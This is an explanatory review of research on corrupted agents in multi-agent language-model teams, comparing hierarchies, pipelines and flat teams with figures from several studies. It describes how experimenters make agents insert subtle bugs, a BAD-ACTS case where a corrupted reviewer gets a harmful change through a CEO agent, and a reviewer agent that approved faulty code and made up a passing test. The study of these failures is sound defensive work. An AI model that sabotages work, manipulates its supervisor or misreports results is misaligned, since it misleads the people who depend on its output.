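# How the role and network position of a corrupted agent affect the damage to a language-model team

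## What are role and position, and how is damage measured?

A language-model team, or multi-agent system, is a group of language models that work on one task by exchanging messages. Each member, called an agent, is a language model with instructions, a share of the task and sometimes tools, such as web search or the ability to run code. Developers use these teams for work such as software development, web research and medical diagnosis. In most experiments, all the agents run on the same underlying model and differ only in their instructions and in which other agents they exchange messages with.

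In a team that writes a program, for example, a planner turns the customer's request into a specification, a coder writes the program, and a reviewer reads the code and either approves it or sends it back. Suppose one of these agents is corrupted, meaning that it produces wrong or harmful output, by error or by design. Papers also call such an agent faulty, malicious, Byzantine or compromised. The other two are sound, though sound agents still make ordinary mistakes. If a corrupted coder puts a bug in a loop, the reviewer has a chance to catch it. If a corrupted planner specifies the wrong program, the coder may build it as specified, and a reviewer that checks the code against the specification will find nothing wrong. A corrupted reviewer writes no code, but it can approve broken work.

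The damage depends on which agent is corrupted, for two possible reasons. One is the agent's role, meaning its job and the powers that come with it. The other is its position in the network, which determines which agents it receives messages from and sends messages to.

### The common topologies

Researchers call the pattern of links a topology and write it as a directed graph, G = (V, E), where V is the set of agents and E is the set of arrows between them. In *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an arrow from u to v means that u sends its answers to v. The agents that receive u's answers are its audience. A link that carries messages both ways counts as two arrows.

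With six agents, the four patterns that recur in the experiments look like this:

| Topology | Links | Who hears whom | Most steps between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | Each agent hears only its neighbors in the line; in a one-way pipeline, only the agent before it | 5 |
| Star | 5 | The hub hears all five leaves; each leaf hears only the hub | 2 |
| Tree (one agent on top, two in the middle, three below) | 5 | Each agent hears the one above it and those directly below it | 4 |
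| Fully connected | 15 | Every agent hears every other | 1 |

A chain, star or tree of n agents has n − 1 links, while a fully connected team has n(n − 1)/2. If messages travel both ways, each link counts as two arrows, so a team of six has 10 arrows in any of the first three layouts and 30 when fully connected. A difference in damage between a chain, a star and a tree of the same size therefore cannot come from the number of links. A star is also a tree with a single level below the top, so a manager with five direct subordinates and a hub with five leaves are the same graph. Calling that graph a "hierarchy" adds that the top agent has the authority to direct the others or decide between their answers.

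The labels are less reliable than the table suggests. In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), all links run one way and no path leads back to its start, so a fully connected team of six has 15 one-way links instead of 30, and the first agent receives no messages from the others. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a hierarchy as a tree without cycles, but its pattern for one, A → (B ↔ C), lets the two subordinates exchange messages.

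The "star" that Yu and colleagues tested seems to be a wheel, which is a star whose leaves also form a ring. They report a network efficiency of 0.833, where efficiency is the average, over all pairs of agents, of one divided by the number of steps between them. A plain star of six agents has five pairs one step apart and ten pairs two steps apart, which gives (5 + 10 × ½)/15 = 0.667. A wheel of six has ten pairs at one step and five at two, which gives (10 + 5 × ½)/15 = 0.833. The leaves in the experiment therefore seem to receive messages from neighboring leaves as well as the hub, so the results do not carry over directly to a plain star.

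A correct graph of a team can still omit details that matter, such as the order in which agents speak and whether they share memory. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a team by its graph, a schedule of who speaks in which round, and a rule for reaching the final decision. In its five-agent star, the center speaks first, the four leaves answer, and the center then decides. A corrupted leaf can therefore influence only the center's last answer, because the other leaves never speak again. If the agents share a workspace, however, even a sparse star may expose everything to everyone, according to *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026).

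### Why role and position are hard to separate

Role and position are distinct in principle. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define a team as a set of agents, a shared environment, a topology and an orchestration policy, and they count an agent's tools as part of the agent. A designer could therefore change what an agent may do without changing its links, or move it elsewhere in the graph and keep its job the same.

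An agent's role determines what it can do, and its position determines which agents it can send messages to. In the programming team, the planner sets the task, the coder writes the code, and the reviewer approves it. Any of them might also have tools that the others lack. If the three work as a pipeline, the planner sends messages only to the coder, so it can influence the reviewer only through the coder's work.

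The team could also have an orchestrator, a top agent that hands out the subtasks, collects the reports and assembles the final program. Its role lets it set the task and decide what the customer receives, and its position lets it communicate directly with all three colleagues. If corrupting it cut the share of working programs from 80% to 30%, the cause could be that its false statements reached every colleague directly, or that the colleagues did good work and it handed in something else. An experiment that corrupts only the orchestrator cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same 50-point loss. The distinction matters in practice because changing the links between agents would address the first problem, while checking the final product would address the second.

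Many published designs have this problem. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) compares errors that start at the hub of a star with errors that start at a leaf, but the hub is also the manager or supervisor and the leaf is a worker. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) assigns each agent a role according to its place in the graph, so the two vary together by design. Chataigner and colleagues come closer to separating role from position by giving five agents the same task and information, but only the center of their star makes the final decision.

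A cleaner test varies either role or position and keeps the other fixed. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) varies only position, giving every agent the same generic instructions and placing the malicious ones at well-connected or peripheral points. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) vary role in a simulated hospital where all agents share one channel. Some of their colluding groups include the agent that controls shared resources, and others consist only of department agents. When the colluders tried to lower the joint result, groups with the resource agent caused a loss of 0.16 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the best achievable outcome. Department-only groups caused a loss of 0.13 to 0.20 with GPT models and 0.07 with Kimi-K2-Instruct. Because all agents had the same audience, the gap suggests that role matters. The evidence is modest because the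 experiment used five random seeds and tested groups of colluders, most of which also had a private channel, rather than a single corrupted agent.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, provide evidence on the same point, although they removed agents rather than corrupting them. Their centralized team links an orchestrator to each worker in both directions, and their hybrid team adds links between all the workers. With one orchestrator and five workers, the hybrid team has 10 + 20 = 30 directed links, which makes it fully connected, so the orchestrator differs from the workers only in role, not in position. They removed every combination of agents from teams of GPT-5.4 agents on PlanCraft, a planning test based on the game Minecraft, and measured how evenly importance was spread, with 1 meaning that all agents matter equally. The score was 0.58 for the centralized team,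 0.60 for the hybrid team and 0.71 for a team of peers. Linking the workers barely changed the score, which suggests that the orchestrator's importance here came more from its role than from its links. Removal is a crude test, however, because a team without its orchestrator may be unable to run at all, whereas a corrupted orchestrator keeps the team running and gives it bad directions.

Jang and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, varied roles and links separately in healthy teams, where an algorithm had fitted both to one type of question. Replacing the roles with ones fitted to other subjects lowered accuracy by 8.6 to 18.6 points on six benchmarks. Replacing the links lowered it by at most 5.4 points and raised it by 2.8 on one benchmark. Roles therefore mattered more than links for accuracy on these tasks, but they may not matter more for the spread of damage,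 because a link that adds little to a healthy team can still carry a false claim.

### How experimenters corrupt an agent

There are four common methods.

- The experimenter rewrites the agent's instructions so that it makes mistakes or argues for a wrong answer, as Yu and colleagues do.
- The experimenter leaves the agent alone and alters its messages before the others receive them, which is one of the two methods of Huang and colleagues.
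- The experimenter replaces the agent's answer in a chosen round with a preset wrong one, as Chataigner and colleagues do.
- The experimenter gives the agent a weaker model and keeps its role, instructions and tools.

These ways of corrupting an agent have different effects. Rewritten instructions last for the whole run, but the agent may fail to follow them. Altering messages lets researchers control exactly how many errors enter. After a forced answer, the agent returns to normal and can correct itself in a later round. A substitute model may do no harm. When Lu and colleagues replaced up to three agents in a GPT-5.4 team with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, success on a set of office tasks rose by 1.5 to 6.5 points.

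The method also affects which agent appears to matter most. On the evenness scale above, the centralized team scored 0.58 when Lu and colleagues removed agents and 0.93 when they replaced the agents' models. The orchestrator stood out from its workers in the first test but differed little from them in the second. A ranking of vulnerable roles therefore applies to the kind of corruption tested and may not apply to others.

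### Two families of damage measure

The first family of measures scores the team's final output by whether the program passes its tests or the final answer is correct. The usual summary is the performance drop, which is the team's score without corruption minus its score with a corrupted member. If 80 of 100 programs pass without corruption and 60 pass with it, the drop is 20 percentage points. Huang and colleagues score their six frameworks this way.

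The second family looks inside the team and counts the members that end up wrong, normally leaving out the corrupted agent itself:

share wrong = sound agents with a wrong final answer ÷ all sound agents

Yu and colleagues measure the reverse, the average accuracy of the uncorrupted agents after each round of discussion. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the corrupted agent gets its intended outcome. It can belong to either family of measures because each study defines success for itself.

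The performance drop and the share of sound agents who end up wrong can give opposite results for a single run. Suppose a plain star of six agents has a sound hub and one corrupted leaf. The team must say which of two sorting routines, A or B, is faster on a certain file, and the right answer is A. The corrupted leaf insists on B and cites an invented benchmark. The hub relays the message, and the four sound leaves, which cannot run code, all switch to B. The hub can run code, so it times both routines and answers A. The delivered answer is correct, so this run adds nothing to the performance drop, yet four of the five sound agents (80%) finished with a false belief. If instead the hub is corrupted and hands in B after all five leaves have reported A, the share wrong is zero but the team has failed.

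The first number matters to a customer who receives only the answer. The second matters if the agents carry the false belief into other tasks or can act on it by themselves.

Gaps of this kind appear in real data, in both directions. In one setting, Chataigner and colleagues forced the answers of four of the five agents in a partly connected team. Afterwards, 10% of individual decisions changed but only 5% of the team's majority decisions did, counting every change, right or wrong. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), the team measure changed more than the individual one. Across 360 runs per condition, misinformation lowered the share of correct individual votes from 75.0% to 24.4%, and the share of runs in which at least three of four agents agreed on the truth from 72.5% to 14.2%.

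This happens because a vote has a threshold. If the sound agents have a large majority, several can switch sides without changing the team's answer, but if the majority is narrow, one or two are enough to change it. In one case from *PropGuard* (2026), eight agents, three of them corrupted, vote on a yes-or-no question. The five sound agents win 5 to 3 at first, but after one round of discussion two of them have switched, and the team gives the wrong answer by 5 to 3.

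When a team produces something other than a vote, false beliefs can spread without much effect on the result. Nakamura and colleagues had several agents in a meeting-scheduling task repeat a false claim about one colleague's availability. Belief in the claim grew roughly in line with the number of agents repeating it, while the quality of the joint schedule was less sensitive. Harm can also grow as it spreads through a team. *HARP* (2026) measures the harm from a single corrupted specialist both locally and across the whole system. Without any defense, the average scores were 0.22 locally and 0.87 for the whole system.

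The number of members counted as wrong also depends on how the experimenter asks. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) had one adversary join a group discussion, then collected the sound agents' final answers in private. On average, 44.8% of those agents gave the false answer, ranging from 19% to 74% across settings. The paper also compared public statements with private answers in runs with three adversaries. Agents held the false answer privately far more often than they endorsed it in the discussion, so a count based on the transcript alone would have been much lower.

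Differences in baselines and units can distort comparisons between studies. Some models change their answers from run to run even without corruption, so Chataigner and colleagues first compare pairs of uncorrupted runs and attribute to the corruption only the change beyond that level. Yu and colleagues describe a fall in accuracy from 95.03% to 66.80% as a decline of 29.7%, which is a relative figure equal to 28.2 percentage points. Their baseline is the same team's accuracy before its members had exchanged any messages, so the fall also includes any effect the discussion would have had without an attacker.

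## Do hierarchies degrade least, and why?

The main evidence that hierarchies degrade least comes from Huang and colleagues, who placed one corrupted agent in each of six existing frameworks and measured how far scores fell. Hierarchical teams lost 5.5 points on average, flat teams 10.5 and linear teams 23.7. It is less clear that the hierarchy itself caused the smaller loss. Huang and colleagues suggest that the top agent could compare rival answers, and some pipelines with a working repair stage have since lost almost nothing.

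### The six-framework experiment

Two of the frameworks are linear, so work passes one way from agent to agent. MetaGPT imitates a software company with five roles, and Self-collaboration has an analyst, a coder and a tester. In the flat frameworks, messages run both ways and no agent is in charge. Camel pairs a "user" agent that asks for improvements with an "assistant" agent that makes them, and SPP has one model play two to five characters. The hierarchical frameworks are MAD, in which two debaters argue before a judge, and AgentVerse, which recruits a team to suit the task (four agents in this experiment).

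Huang and colleagues gave these teams four tasks: solving 164 short Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark, answering 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translating 100 ambiguous sentences, and picking the answer that humans judged better in each of 80 pairs of chatbot answers. Each task has a score from 0 to 100, so they could average across tasks. The samples are small, so one arithmetic question is worth two points.

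They corrupted one agent at a time, using two methods. AutoTransform has a language model rewrite the agent's instructions so that it keeps its role but makes mistakes the other agents are unlikely to detect. AutoInject instead alters the agent's messages. By default, it replaces a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message with wrong ones.

Under AutoTransform, the number of errors varied widely. GPT-3.5 agents told to put errors in 20% of their lines of code put them in 1.6% on average. With a target of 40%, they averaged 9.5%, and individual cases ranged from 0% to 90%.

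The performance drops were as follows, in points:

| Model and method | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | 17.4 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoInject | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o, AutoTransform | 37.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, AutoInject | 23.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Average | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

The order is the same in every row. Without corruption, the three structures scored almost equally (55.6, 54.4 and 53.0 with GPT-3.5, and 67.2, 67.5 and 67.8 with GPT-4o), so lower starting scores do not explain the hierarchies' smaller losses.

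In their conclusion, Huang and colleagues quote different figures for the hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2%. These match the relative losses with GPT-3.5, where 6.43 points out of 53.00 is 12.1% and 4.88 out of 53.00 is 9.2%. The 5.5 figure is in percentage points and also covers GPT-4o.

The damage depended heavily on the task. Averaged over frameworks, models and methods, the drop was 22.6 points for code, 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for comparing chatbot answers and 4.7 for translation. One wrong line often makes a program fail its tests, whereas a translation can still score well despite an odd word.

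Under AutoTransform, switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o more than doubled the linear teams' loss but barely changed the hierarchies' loss. Huang and colleagues explain that when other agents asked for corrections, corrupted GPT-3.5 agents gradually lost track of the instruction to make mistakes, while GPT-4o agents followed it more reliably.

Both models are now old. The same paper includes a check with the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B. Under AutoTransform, hierarchical teams lost 9.2 points, flat teams 37.8 and linear teams 61.9. Under AutoInject the losses were 20.5, 40.2 and 35.1, so hierarchical teams still lost least, but flat teams lost more than linear ones. With o1-mini, an early reasoning model, hierarchical teams lost 18 and 4 points on the arithmetic questions, and linear teams lost as much as 64. The 2026 experiments described below use newer models, but they test only parts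 of the result and do not repeat the comparison of six frameworks.

### What the three labels stood for

Each average comes from very few frameworks. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the coding task, so on the other three tasks "linear" means MetaGPT and "flat" means Camel. Camel has two agents, and with two agents a chain, a star and a fully connected team are the same graph. The frameworks also differ in team size and prompts, and Huang and colleagues had to rewrite some prompts to fit the teams to all four tasks.

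The coding results with GPT-3.5 and AutoInject show how much frameworks with the same label can differ. In this table, "wrong logic" means code that runs but does the wrong thing, and "broken syntax" means code that breaks the language's rules.

| Framework | Structure | Agents | Corrupted agent | Final agent | Clean score | Drop, wrong logic | Drop, broken syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
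| MetaGPT | Linear | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer | 50.0 | 23.2 | 20.7 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 3 | Coder | Tester | 76.2 | 35.3 | 0.6 |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | Assistant | User | 62.2 | 32.9 | 19.5 |
| SPP | Flat | 2–5 | Programmer | AI assistant | 65.2 | 30.4 | 36.5 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | Debater | Judge | 62.2 | 8.5 | −4.9 (a gain) |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver | Critic | 72.6 | 23.2 | 29.3 |

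With wrong logic, AgentVerse lost the same number of points as MetaGPT, a linear pipeline, so the hierarchical advantage on code comes mostly from MAD. With broken syntax, AgentVerse lost more than either linear pipeline, and the two pipelines lost slightly less on average than the two hierarchical frameworks (10.7 points against 12.2). Self-collaboration lost almost no points to broken syntax, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its use of an external compiler. It had no comparable check on logic and lost 35.3 points to wrong logic.

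The hierarchies' advantage is clearer when corruption is heavier. When AutoInject put errors in 60% of the lines of every message, the two hierarchies, MAD and AgentVerse, lost 14.8 and 34.8 points, while the other four frameworks lost between 43.3 and 57.9.

In the table, the corrupted agent was always a producer, such as a debater, solver or coder, and never the judge or critic. The last agent in all six teams was therefore uncorrupted, so the finding that hierarchies degrade least applies only to hierarchies with an uncorrupted top agent. Losses were larger when the researchers instead corrupted the agents that assign work in Camel and MetaGPT.

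A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of layout. Huang and colleagues gave the arithmetic questions to two teams of four GPT-3.5 agents, a star with one leader and a fully connected team. The star's score fell from 36% to 30% under AutoTransform and to 28% under AutoInject. The fully connected team's score fell from 28% to 20% and 16%, respectively. With 50 questions, the star lost three and four correct answers, and the fully connected team lost four and six. The star lost fewer, as expected, but a difference of one or two questions is weak evidence.

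Nor do chains always come last. In *NetSafe*, which tracks how false answers spread among agents, Yu and colleagues rank them the other way.

### Why injected errors sometimes helped

MAD wrote better programs when AutoInject broke the syntax of one debater's code than when it left the code alone. In the main comparison, injected errors also raised at least one score for each of MAD, AgentVerse and Camel. The largest gain was 12.1%, when MAD used GPT-3.5 to compare chatbot answers.

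Huang and colleagues give two reasons why an added error can help a team. First, an obvious error can make another agent ask for a correction, and the rewrite may also fix earlier mistakes. In one Camel run, the assistant had written a Fibonacci function that already contained an error, and AutoInject added another. The user agent noticed only the added error and asked for a correction, but the assistant's rewrite fixed both. Second, debaters that run on the same model can get stuck repeating the same arguments, and an unexpected claim can end the repetition.

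Both mechanisms work best when the error is easy to see and the agent that made it will correct it. In a test where one message in five contained errors, raising the share of wrong lines in those messages from 40% to 60% improved the scores of MetaGPT, Self-collaboration and MAD by 2.4 to 4.3 points. AutoInject alters an agent's message, but the agent itself still works normally and can correct the error when another agent objects. Under AutoTransform, the agent is still under instructions to make mistakes. The only gain under AutoTransform in the main comparison was for MAD with GPT-4o on the task of comparing chatbot answers.

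The averages count each of these gains as a negative drop, which makes the hierarchies look somewhat better than they would against a persistent saboteur. No linear framework had such a gain in the main comparison. But the hierarchies also lost least under AutoTransform, so the gains cannot explain the whole ranking.

### What a second answer is worth

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' resilience to the top agent seeing several versions of an answer from agents doing the same subtask. In the pipelines, one agent wrote the code, and the agents after it had only that version to check.

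Suppose that a sound producer gets 80% of tasks right and a corrupted one gets 30% right. In a pipeline, the producer hands its answer to a sound tester, which repairs 10% of wrong answers and leaves right answers alone. The team's accuracy is then:

- without corruption, 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 82%
- with a corrupted producer, 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 37%

In a hierarchy, two producers answer independently and a sound judge chooses between their answers. If both producers are right or both are wrong, so is the team. If only one is right, the judge picks the right answer 90% of the time.

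- Without corruption, both are right in 64% of tasks and exactly one is right in 32%, which gives 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.90 = 93%.
- With one corrupted producer, both are right in 24% of tasks and exactly one is right in 62%, which gives 0.24 + 0.62 × 0.90 = 80%.

The pipeline loses 45 points and the hierarchy loses 13, although both teams have the same kind of corrupted producer and end with a sound agent. Most of the protection comes from the 56% of tasks in which the sound producer is right and the corrupted one is wrong. The judge gets nine in ten of these right. The pipeline has no second producer, so its tester has to find and repair the error itself.

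The same calculation works for other numbers. Let s be the accuracy of a sound producer, c the accuracy of a corrupted one, r the share of errors that the tester repairs, and q the share of split cases in which the judge picks the right answer. Then:

pipeline drop = (s − c) × (1 − r)

hierarchy drop = (s − c) × (s + q − 2sq)

With the numbers above, the pipeline passes on 90% of the difference between a sound and a corrupted producer, and the hierarchy passes on 26%. Even a judge that chose at random would limit the loss to 25 points, because it would decide half of the split cases correctly. With a perfect judge, the team would still lose 10 points, on tasks that the remaining sound producer gets wrong and a second sound producer would have got right.

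If the tester repaired 90% of errors instead of 10%, the pipeline would lose 5 points. At any repair rate above 74%, the pipeline would lose less than the hierarchy. Neither formula depends on which agent has authority over the others.

The example favors the hierarchy in two ways. Agents that run on the same model tend to fail on the same tasks, so a second answer helps less than the calculation suggests. The example also assumes that the judge is as accurate when an agent is trying to mislead it as when the wrong answer is an honest mistake.

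Results from single agents fit the idea that the pipelines' later stages repaired little. Huang and colleagues found that a lone GPT-3.5 agent lost 16.3 points under AutoInject, while the linear teams lost 17.4. The extra agents raised the overall score but did not reduce the loss. They did reduce it under AutoTransform, where the lone agent lost 26.4 points and the linear teams again lost 17.4.

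### Pipelines with a working review

If effective review can replace a second answer, adding it to a pipeline should remove most of the loss. Huang and colleagues tried two ways of adding review. The Challenger is a passage in each agent's instructions that allows the agent to dispute what it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message between the others and corrects the errors it finds.

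They tested both on Self-collaboration, which had lost the most on code. Its scores on the coding task were:

| Addition | No corruption | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Under AutoTransform, the two additions together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 lost points, or 96.4%. The team still had a single coder and no manager, which suggests that review matters more than hierarchy itself. The Challenger provides clearer evidence for this because it adds no agent or link. The Inspector has a central position because it reads and can rewrite everything, and the protection it provides depends on it being uncorrupted.

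McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, studied the same question with newer models and a simplified version of MetaGPT. A product manager, an architect and a project manager prepare the work, an engineer writes the code, and a quality engineer reviews it. In one version, the engineer's code is final regardless of the review. In the other, if the quality engineer reports problems, the code goes to a fixer, which writes the final version. Only the engineer was corrupted, through instructions to insert subtle bugs.

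They ran both versions on the 164 HumanEval problems with ten open-weight models from the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 families. Within each run, all the agents used the same model. The drops for some of the models were:

| Model | Drop without fixer | Drop with fixer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 20.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 53.7 | 0.6 |
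| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 27.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 23.8 | 2.4 |

Without a fixer, larger models generally did more damage, because they were better at writing bugs on request. The smallest models failed most problems even without sabotage, so there were few correct solutions to break. When the team had a fixer, larger models were also better at repairing the bugs. For the largest Qwen model, the corrupted engineer broke 88 problems in the pipeline without a fixer and one in the pipeline with a fixer.

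The drops without a fixer were statistically significant for every model of 9 billion parameters or more. With a fixer, no drop was significant after correction for multiple tests, though this does not show that the loss was zero. With the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the corrupted engineer still broke 11 problems and accidentally fixed three.

McAllister and colleagues conclude that the weakness of linear teams may come from a lack of correction rather than the layout. Two features of their design made correction easier than it might be elsewhere. The largest Qwen model solved 97.6% of the problems without corruption, so a fixer running on it could probably have written most of the functions by itself. Each agent also read the output of all earlier agents through a shared memory. In one run, the three planning agents gave the correct limit for a loop, the engineer's code stopped one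 step too early, and the quality engineer caught the mistake. The experiment did not test a corrupted architect, which would remove some of this correct planning.

Among models of 9 billion parameters or more, sabotage still got through review in 19 cases. In seven of them, the quality engineer approved the faulty code after reading it without running any tests, and in one case it made up a passing result for an input on which the code fails. In 11 cases, the quality engineer reported a problem but the fixer's version still failed. In the last case, a bug in the experiment's software caused the fixer to be skipped.

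The linear teams in the earlier experiment had a means of correction, but it was ineffective against wrong logic. Both teams ended in a tester, and Self-collaboration recovered from nearly all broken syntax. McAllister and colleagues' description of these teams as having no correction mechanism is therefore too strong.

Review may help less on longer tasks. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents working at a computer's command line tried to check their work in 99.5% of cases. Many wrong solutions still passed, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. These agents checked their own work, so a separate reviewer might do better. Still, a review step does not guarantee a high repair rate, and the pipeline's protection in the worked example depends entirely on that rate.

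*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence by measuring the share of normally solved tasks that a team still solves after a fault. When the fault was a plan that could not be carried out, MetaGPT still solved 56% of these tasks with GPT-5 and 44% with DeepSeek-V3. Table-Critic still solved more than 89% with both models. In Table-Critic, one agent answers a question about a table, a judge checks the reasoning, and other agents revise it if the judge finds an error. Review alone cannot be assumed to explain the gap, because MetaGPT had a different task, writing programs.

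In a further test on the same task, Jia and colleagues inserted errors into the first agent's reasoning and instructed the judge to trust whatever that agent wrote. Table-Critic then kept only 6% of its tasks with GPT-5, but 71% with DeepSeek-V3 because the judge often ignored the instruction and checked anyway. The links between the agents had not changed, so a loop in the graph gives little protection unless the judge uses it to check the work.

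### Hierarchies without a second answer

The explanation can also be tested with a hierarchy whose top agent has only one source. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a team and compared it with two others on 100 tasks, including web browsing, software repair and office work. They ran more than 29,000 trials with three models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two from the Qwen family. The faults were lost, late, incomplete or altered messages, not corrupted agents.

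In their hierarchy, a supervisor gives a task to one worker, receives the worker's evidence and makes the decision. Their sequential team passes the same work along a chain. Their "flat" team is the same chain with an extra link that carries the worker's evidence directly to the agent that makes the decision. Under communication faults, the success rate was 3.2% for the hierarchy and 3.3% for the chain, so having a supervisor made practically no difference. The chain with the extra link had a success rate of 53.0%.

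The extra link helped only when it carried good information. When the fault affected the worker's evidence on its way to the verifier, the flat team's success rate was 66.5 points higher than the chain's for lost messages and 42.3 points higher for altered ones. When the fault occurred earlier, before the evidence split into two paths, the difference was less than 0.7 points. In a smaller test, the flat team succeeded in all 18 runs when one path was corrupted and in none when every path was corrupted.

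The result has limited implications for corrupted agents because both paths start from the same worker. A second path would not help if that worker had produced false evidence. To guard against that, the team needs a second source of evidence, such as MAD's other debater, or a reviewer that can check the evidence independently.

Results for random failures are more mixed. *ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a fixed chance of answering randomly in each round and measured how well accuracy held up as that chance rose from 0 to 1. Across 30 random graphs on a chess task, teams with more agents and more links generally held up better, which fits the redundancy explanation. However, in a case study with equal numbers of agents and links, a hierarchical graph did better than a centralized one, so layout can matter when the amount of redundancy is the same. "Hierarchical" here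 describes only the shape of the graph, because the final answer combined all the agents' responses and no top agent had the power to choose it.

Structure appears to have a modest effect on finished tasks when agents make ordinary mistakes. Kim and colleagues divided each team's error rate by that of a single agent and found ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3. Teams with some form of verification contained errors better than teams whose agents worked separately and had their outputs joined without comparison. The experiment included no corrupted agents, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap would be under sabotage.

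A sound manager that receives only one report is therefore in much the same position as the tester in a pipeline. Wang and Mannby (2026) found in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* that strong orchestrators often repeated a weaker sub-agent's error when its report was their only evidence.

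## When does a sound top agent fail to contain a corrupted subordinate?

A top agent that accepts a corrupted subordinate's report may repeat a wrong answer or, more seriously, order another agent to act on the report. The subordinate includes a request or recommendation in its ordinary report, and the top agent treats it as part of the job and delegates the action to whichever agent has the right tools. That agent then receives the request as an order from its manager rather than from a colleague. In this way, the corrupted agent can get something done that it lacks the tools and links to do itself.

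*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) includes a transcript of an attack that follows this route. In a simulated software company, the other agents can talk only to the CEO agent. The corrupted reviewer's goal was to get a particular outside library into a game the team was writing, but it was not allowed to write code and could not contact the programmer. It recommended a library in its code reviews, the CEO copied the recommendation into the programmer's next task, and the programmer added the library. The CEO then asked the same reviewer to check the new code, and the reviewer approved it. The testing agent reported that everything had passed, but the simulated testing tool always reports this. The added library had a slightly different name from the target, so the transcript illustrates the route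 better than it illustrates a strict success.

### How often subordinates got through

The transcript comes from BAD-ACTS, a benchmark with 238 harmful actions, such as deleting a file or sending an unauthorized message. It has five simulated teams:

- a travel agency in which all agents can contact each other
- a personal assistant with a planner and four specialists
- a software company with a CEO and six specialists
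- a financial newspaper with a chief editor, two middle managers (a researcher and an editor) and their staff
- a debate in which five agents speak in a fixed order

Nöther and colleagues corrupted each agent in turn and gave it a harmful action that a different agent would have to carry out. All agents in a team ran on the same model. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1, and ran each setting three times.

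The overall success rates, from 40% to 82% depending on the model, count an action as achieved if any choice of corrupted agent, including the top agent, achieved it. Averaged over the choice of corrupted agent, the rates are 28% to 53%. The gap is especially wide in the software company, where the rates for GPT-4.1 teams are 81% and 28%.

For the question of containment, the breakdown by role is more useful. These are the success rates in the software company, in percent:

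| Corrupted agent | Target: files | Target: programmer | Target: CEO | Target: file manager | Target: code runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 72 | 83 | – | 100 | 0 |
| Designer | 17 | 22 | 67 | 67 | 50 |
| Reviewer | 14 | 28 | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Programmer | 10 | – | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| Tester | 10 | 28 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| File manager | 10 | 6 | 0 | – | 0 |

The percentages imply 29 actions in the first column, 18 in the second and only two or three in each of the last three, so the rates in those three columns are weak evidence. The appendix does not name the model that produced these rates.

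The first two columns can be used to estimate how much a sound CEO filters out. A corrupted CEO got the programmer to carry out 83% of the harmful actions. Corrupted subordinates, who had to go through a sound CEO, managed 21% on average. If the programmer obeys a sound CEO as readily as a corrupted one, the sound CEO passed on about a quarter of its subordinates' harmful requests. For files, the same calculation gives about a sixth (12% against 72%). These estimates are rough because a corrupted CEO can also keep pressing until it succeeds, but they suggest that a sound top agent stops most attempts and lets a substantial minority through.

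In the travel agency, specialists could approach each other directly. Corrupted specialists without access to the messaging system got the messaging agent to send a harmful message in 42% of cases, more than half the corrupted planner's rate of 77%. This fits the idea that routing everything through a sound top agent helps. The averages across all eight models fit it too, as they were lowest for the two teams built around a single center (26% for the personal assistant and 28% for the software company, against 42% for the travel agency). But the teams had different tasks and different harmful actions, and with Mistral's model the software company did worse than the travel agency.

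Nöther and colleagues suggest that specialists make weaker attackers because a request for a risky action is unexpected from a specialist, whereas a planner is supposed to give orders. If that is right, a specialist loses this disadvantage when a sound top agent accepts its request and passes it on, because the other agents then receive it as an order.

Approval by two sound superiors is weak protection when a subordinate's output is already the finished product, as in the newspaper. When the target was one of the two editors, a corrupted writer succeeded in 94% of cases, slightly more than a corrupted chief editor (88%). A corrupted researcher succeeded in 18% and a corrupted researcher's assistant in 9%. The writer probably succeeds more often than the researcher because it supplies the text of the article, which the editors only have to leave alone, while a point planted by the researcher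 must survive the chief editor's summary and the writer's rewriting.

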